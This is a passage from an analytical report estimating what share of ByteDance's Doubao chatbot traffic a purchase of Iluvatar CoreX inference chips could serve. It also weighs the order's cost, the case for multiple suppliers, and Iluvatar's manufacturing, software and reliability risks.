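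Judging by the anonymous denials in late June, the purchase didn't go ahead in the summer, though ByteDance may have bought chips later. If it did, every 10,000 chips would handle about 0.5% of Doubao's June traffic, assuming 1,000 tokens a second per chip.

### The order's cost and its share of the load

At Huatai's average price, the order would cost 600 million yuan, which is just under 0.4% of ByteDance's preliminary 2026 budget of 160 billion yuan and 0.3% of the later figure of 200 billion. At the average price from early 2025, it would cost about 460 million. If 10,000 of the chips were Tiangais at 30,600 yuan each, the total would be about 790 million, still only about 0.5% of the preliminary budget.

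Doubao processed 180 trillion tokens a day in June, or about 2.1 billion a second. If each chip handles 1,000 tokens a second, 50,000 chips would handle 50 million a second, or 2.4% of the load. That is 4.3 trillion tokens a day, about as much as Doubao's daily volume grew each week between March and June.

The speed per chip is the weakest part of this estimate. The next table repeats the estimate with speeds that Huawei published for its Ascend 910 running DeepSeek-R1. The last row uses the earlier example of an agent that sends 9,000 cached tokens and 1,000 new ones and gets a 500-token answer. It combines Huawei's prefill speed with its faster decode speed and assumes that cached tokens take no chip time.

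| Work | Tokens per chip per second | Trillion tokens a day on 50,000 chips | Share of June volume | Days of growth covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed average | 1,000 | 4.3 | 2.4% | 7 |
| Decode, 15-millisecond limit | 538 | 2.3 | 1.3% | 4 |
| Decode, 50-millisecond limit | 1,943 | 8.4 | 4.7% | 13 |
| Prefill | 5,655 | 24.4 | 14% | 37 |
| Agent request, mostly cached | 24,200 | 104.5 | 58% | 160 |

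The estimate differs by a factor of 45 between the second row and the last, mainly because Doubao's total counts a cached token the same as a generated one. The 58% is certainly too high, because cached tokens take some chip time and an Ascend 910 is a much larger chip than a Zhikai. If each chip ran at a fifth of the Ascend's speed, 50,000 of them would carry about 12% of Doubao's traffic if all of it were agent requests like this one, and about 1% if all of it were decode at the 50-millisecond limit.

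Chips that are busy only half the time would carry half the share shown in each row. For a mixture of chat and agents, a few per cent is a sensible estimate, though the true figure could be much higher or lower.

Orders of this size therefore can't keep up with Doubao's growth. At 1,000 tokens a second, ByteDance would need about 700,000 such chips to handle the 60 trillion daily tokens it was adding each quarter. ByteDance can afford the roughly 8.3 billion yuan they would cost, but Huatai expected Iluvatar to ship only a little over 100,000 chips to all its customers in 2026.

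### The case for more suppliers

Li Yuxuan of ModelBest told Yicai that large internet companies buy from several chipmakers for security of supply, bargaining power and cost. Li added that Chinese chips had become good enough for inference, making more suppliers realistic options for large deployments.

Wang Zhan, co-chief executive of the Chinese inference-chip company Sunrise, told Yicai that competition now depends on who can offer the cheapest tokens, and that domestic inference chips have good cost-effectiveness and performance per watt in specific uses. Wang sells such chips, but published figures partly support the claim about performance per watt. The Tiangai 100 has 4.0 GB a second of memory bandwidth per watt, close to the H100's 4.3, but less than a quarter of the H100's arithmetic performance per watt. Such a chip can be competitive for decode but a poor choice for long new prompts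 or video.

But the chip is a small part of the cost of a token. In the earlier cost example, a 20% discount on the chip would cut the cost per token by only 6%. If Iluvatar's software made the chip 10% slower than a rival's, ByteDance would lose more than it gained from the discount.

The order gives ByteDance a little bargaining power. Its 600 million yuan is about a tenth of Cambricon's half-year revenue, so Cambricon would notice losing that much business to Iluvatar. Huawei would hardly care, because it already has far more demand than it can meet. A threat to shift orders to Iluvatar becomes more credible once ByteDance has run Doubao on Iluvatar's chips and could quickly order more. That is a good reason to place a modest first order, even if the chips themselves save nothing.

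Security of supply is in theory the best of Li's three arguments, because with several suppliers, one supplier's failure would stop only part of ByteDance's expansion. The argument holds only if the suppliers don't all depend on the same factories. If Iluvatar, Huawei and Cambricon compete for the same manufacturing lines and memory chips, an order placed with Iluvatar may take capacity away from the other two. A different designer adds chips only if it has access to production that they can't use, or if it had reserved capacity that nobody else was buying for inference.

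In May, Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, expected Chinese AI chips to become available in large quantities in the second half of 2026, according to Reuters. By December, Reuters' sources described a continuing shortage. Both may be right, since supply can grow quickly and still fall behind demand. During a shortage, a company that can deliver 50,000 mediocre but adequate chips is valuable.

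### Can Iluvatar deliver?

The most serious doubt is about manufacturing. Liu reported that analysts thought Iluvatar was the best placed of the second-tier chipmakers to benefit from ByteDance's spending, but only if those companies could deliver at scale. According to Caixin, Iluvatar's chip packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory and seals both in a case, was disrupted from November 2024 to February 2025. Iluvatar then had to move the work to another company. From May to July 2025, it was unsure whether it could keep using American chip-design software, and it decided to favor vendors from other countries.

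The November 2026 export rule could hurt Iluvatar again. EvoKernel lists a 7-nanometre process for the Tiangai 100, which is far more advanced than the processes TSMC was steering Chinese designers towards. To make a chip of the same class, Iluvatar would need SMIC or another manufacturer whose advanced capacity is scarce. The rule would not affect chips that Iluvatar had already made or stockpiled by November.

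Iluvatar has spent heavily to secure parts. Its operations used 2,786 million yuan of cash in the first half of 2026, almost three times its revenue. Prepayments and similar assets tripled to 1,942 million yuan. It also paid 100 million yuan for shares in SJ Semiconductor, a packaging company. Iluvatar said it bought them because it expected a return. The 0.27% stake gives it no control, but may help its relationship with a company whose services it could need.

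After the July share sale, lack of money is no longer Iluvatar's immediate obstacle. Kirkland & Ellis lists supply-chain resilience and strategic procurement first among the sale's purposes. Lee reports that about 60% of the net proceeds, or HK$4.22 billion (about 3.6 billion yuan), is for these purposes, and that Iluvatar wanted to buy parts in advance because memory and other components were scarce. At the Zhikai's gross margin, a 12,000-yuan chip costs Iluvatar about 7,700 yuan, so the money could pay for more than 400,000 of them if the parts were available.

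### Software and reliability

Each additional type of chip also needs software work. Iluvatar CoreX says in its annual report that its new development platform is compatible with mainstream GPU programming methods and has made moving code to its chips more than 80% more efficient. Engineers can supposedly move individual operations within minutes. By mid-2026, developers had adapted more than 650 common models through its open-source community. These claims matter less to ByteDance than to a hospital or a bank, because the main Doubao models aren't public. ByteDance and Iluvatar would have to adapt them together and repeat some of the work whenever the models change.

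The engineering cost per chip falls as the number of chips rises. If 50 engineers who cost a million yuan each spent a year on the job, the total would be 50 million yuan. Spread over 50,000 chips, that adds 1,000 yuan to the price of each, or about 8%. Spread over 5,000, it adds 10,000 yuan, or about 80%. This favours a few large orders over many small ones, and may explain why ByteDance would discuss tens of thousands of chips with a supplier it had hardly used. It also counts against adding Iluvatar and Kunlunxin at the same time.

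Peddie (2026), in *Iluvatar CoreX turns demand into profit*, takes the half-year results as a sign of commercial progress that makes it more important for the company to handle software, manufacturing and customer deployment well. Iluvatar has limited experience with very large customers. It says that its communication software can run stable clusters of 10,000 chips, a fifth of the number ByteDance would be running. Its customers averaged 180 chips each up to mid-2025, which suggests that few had tried a cluster of that size.

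ByteDance could use fairly unreliable chips for inference. At the failure rate Meta had in training, 50,000 chips would have about 27 failures a day. If Iluvatar's chips failed ten times as often, ByteDance would lose about 270 a day. Even if each took a full day to repair, only about 0.5% of the chips would be out of service at any time. The repairs would cost money, but most users would not notice the failures.

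Chips that miscalculate without stopping are more dangerous than chips that stop, because a chatbot can give a worse answer without anyone realising the hardware is at fault. ByteDance could look for these errors by rerunning a small sample of requests on its Nvidia chips and comparing the results. It could also start the new chips on work where a bad answer does little harm, such as drafting synthetic data that another model checks before use.
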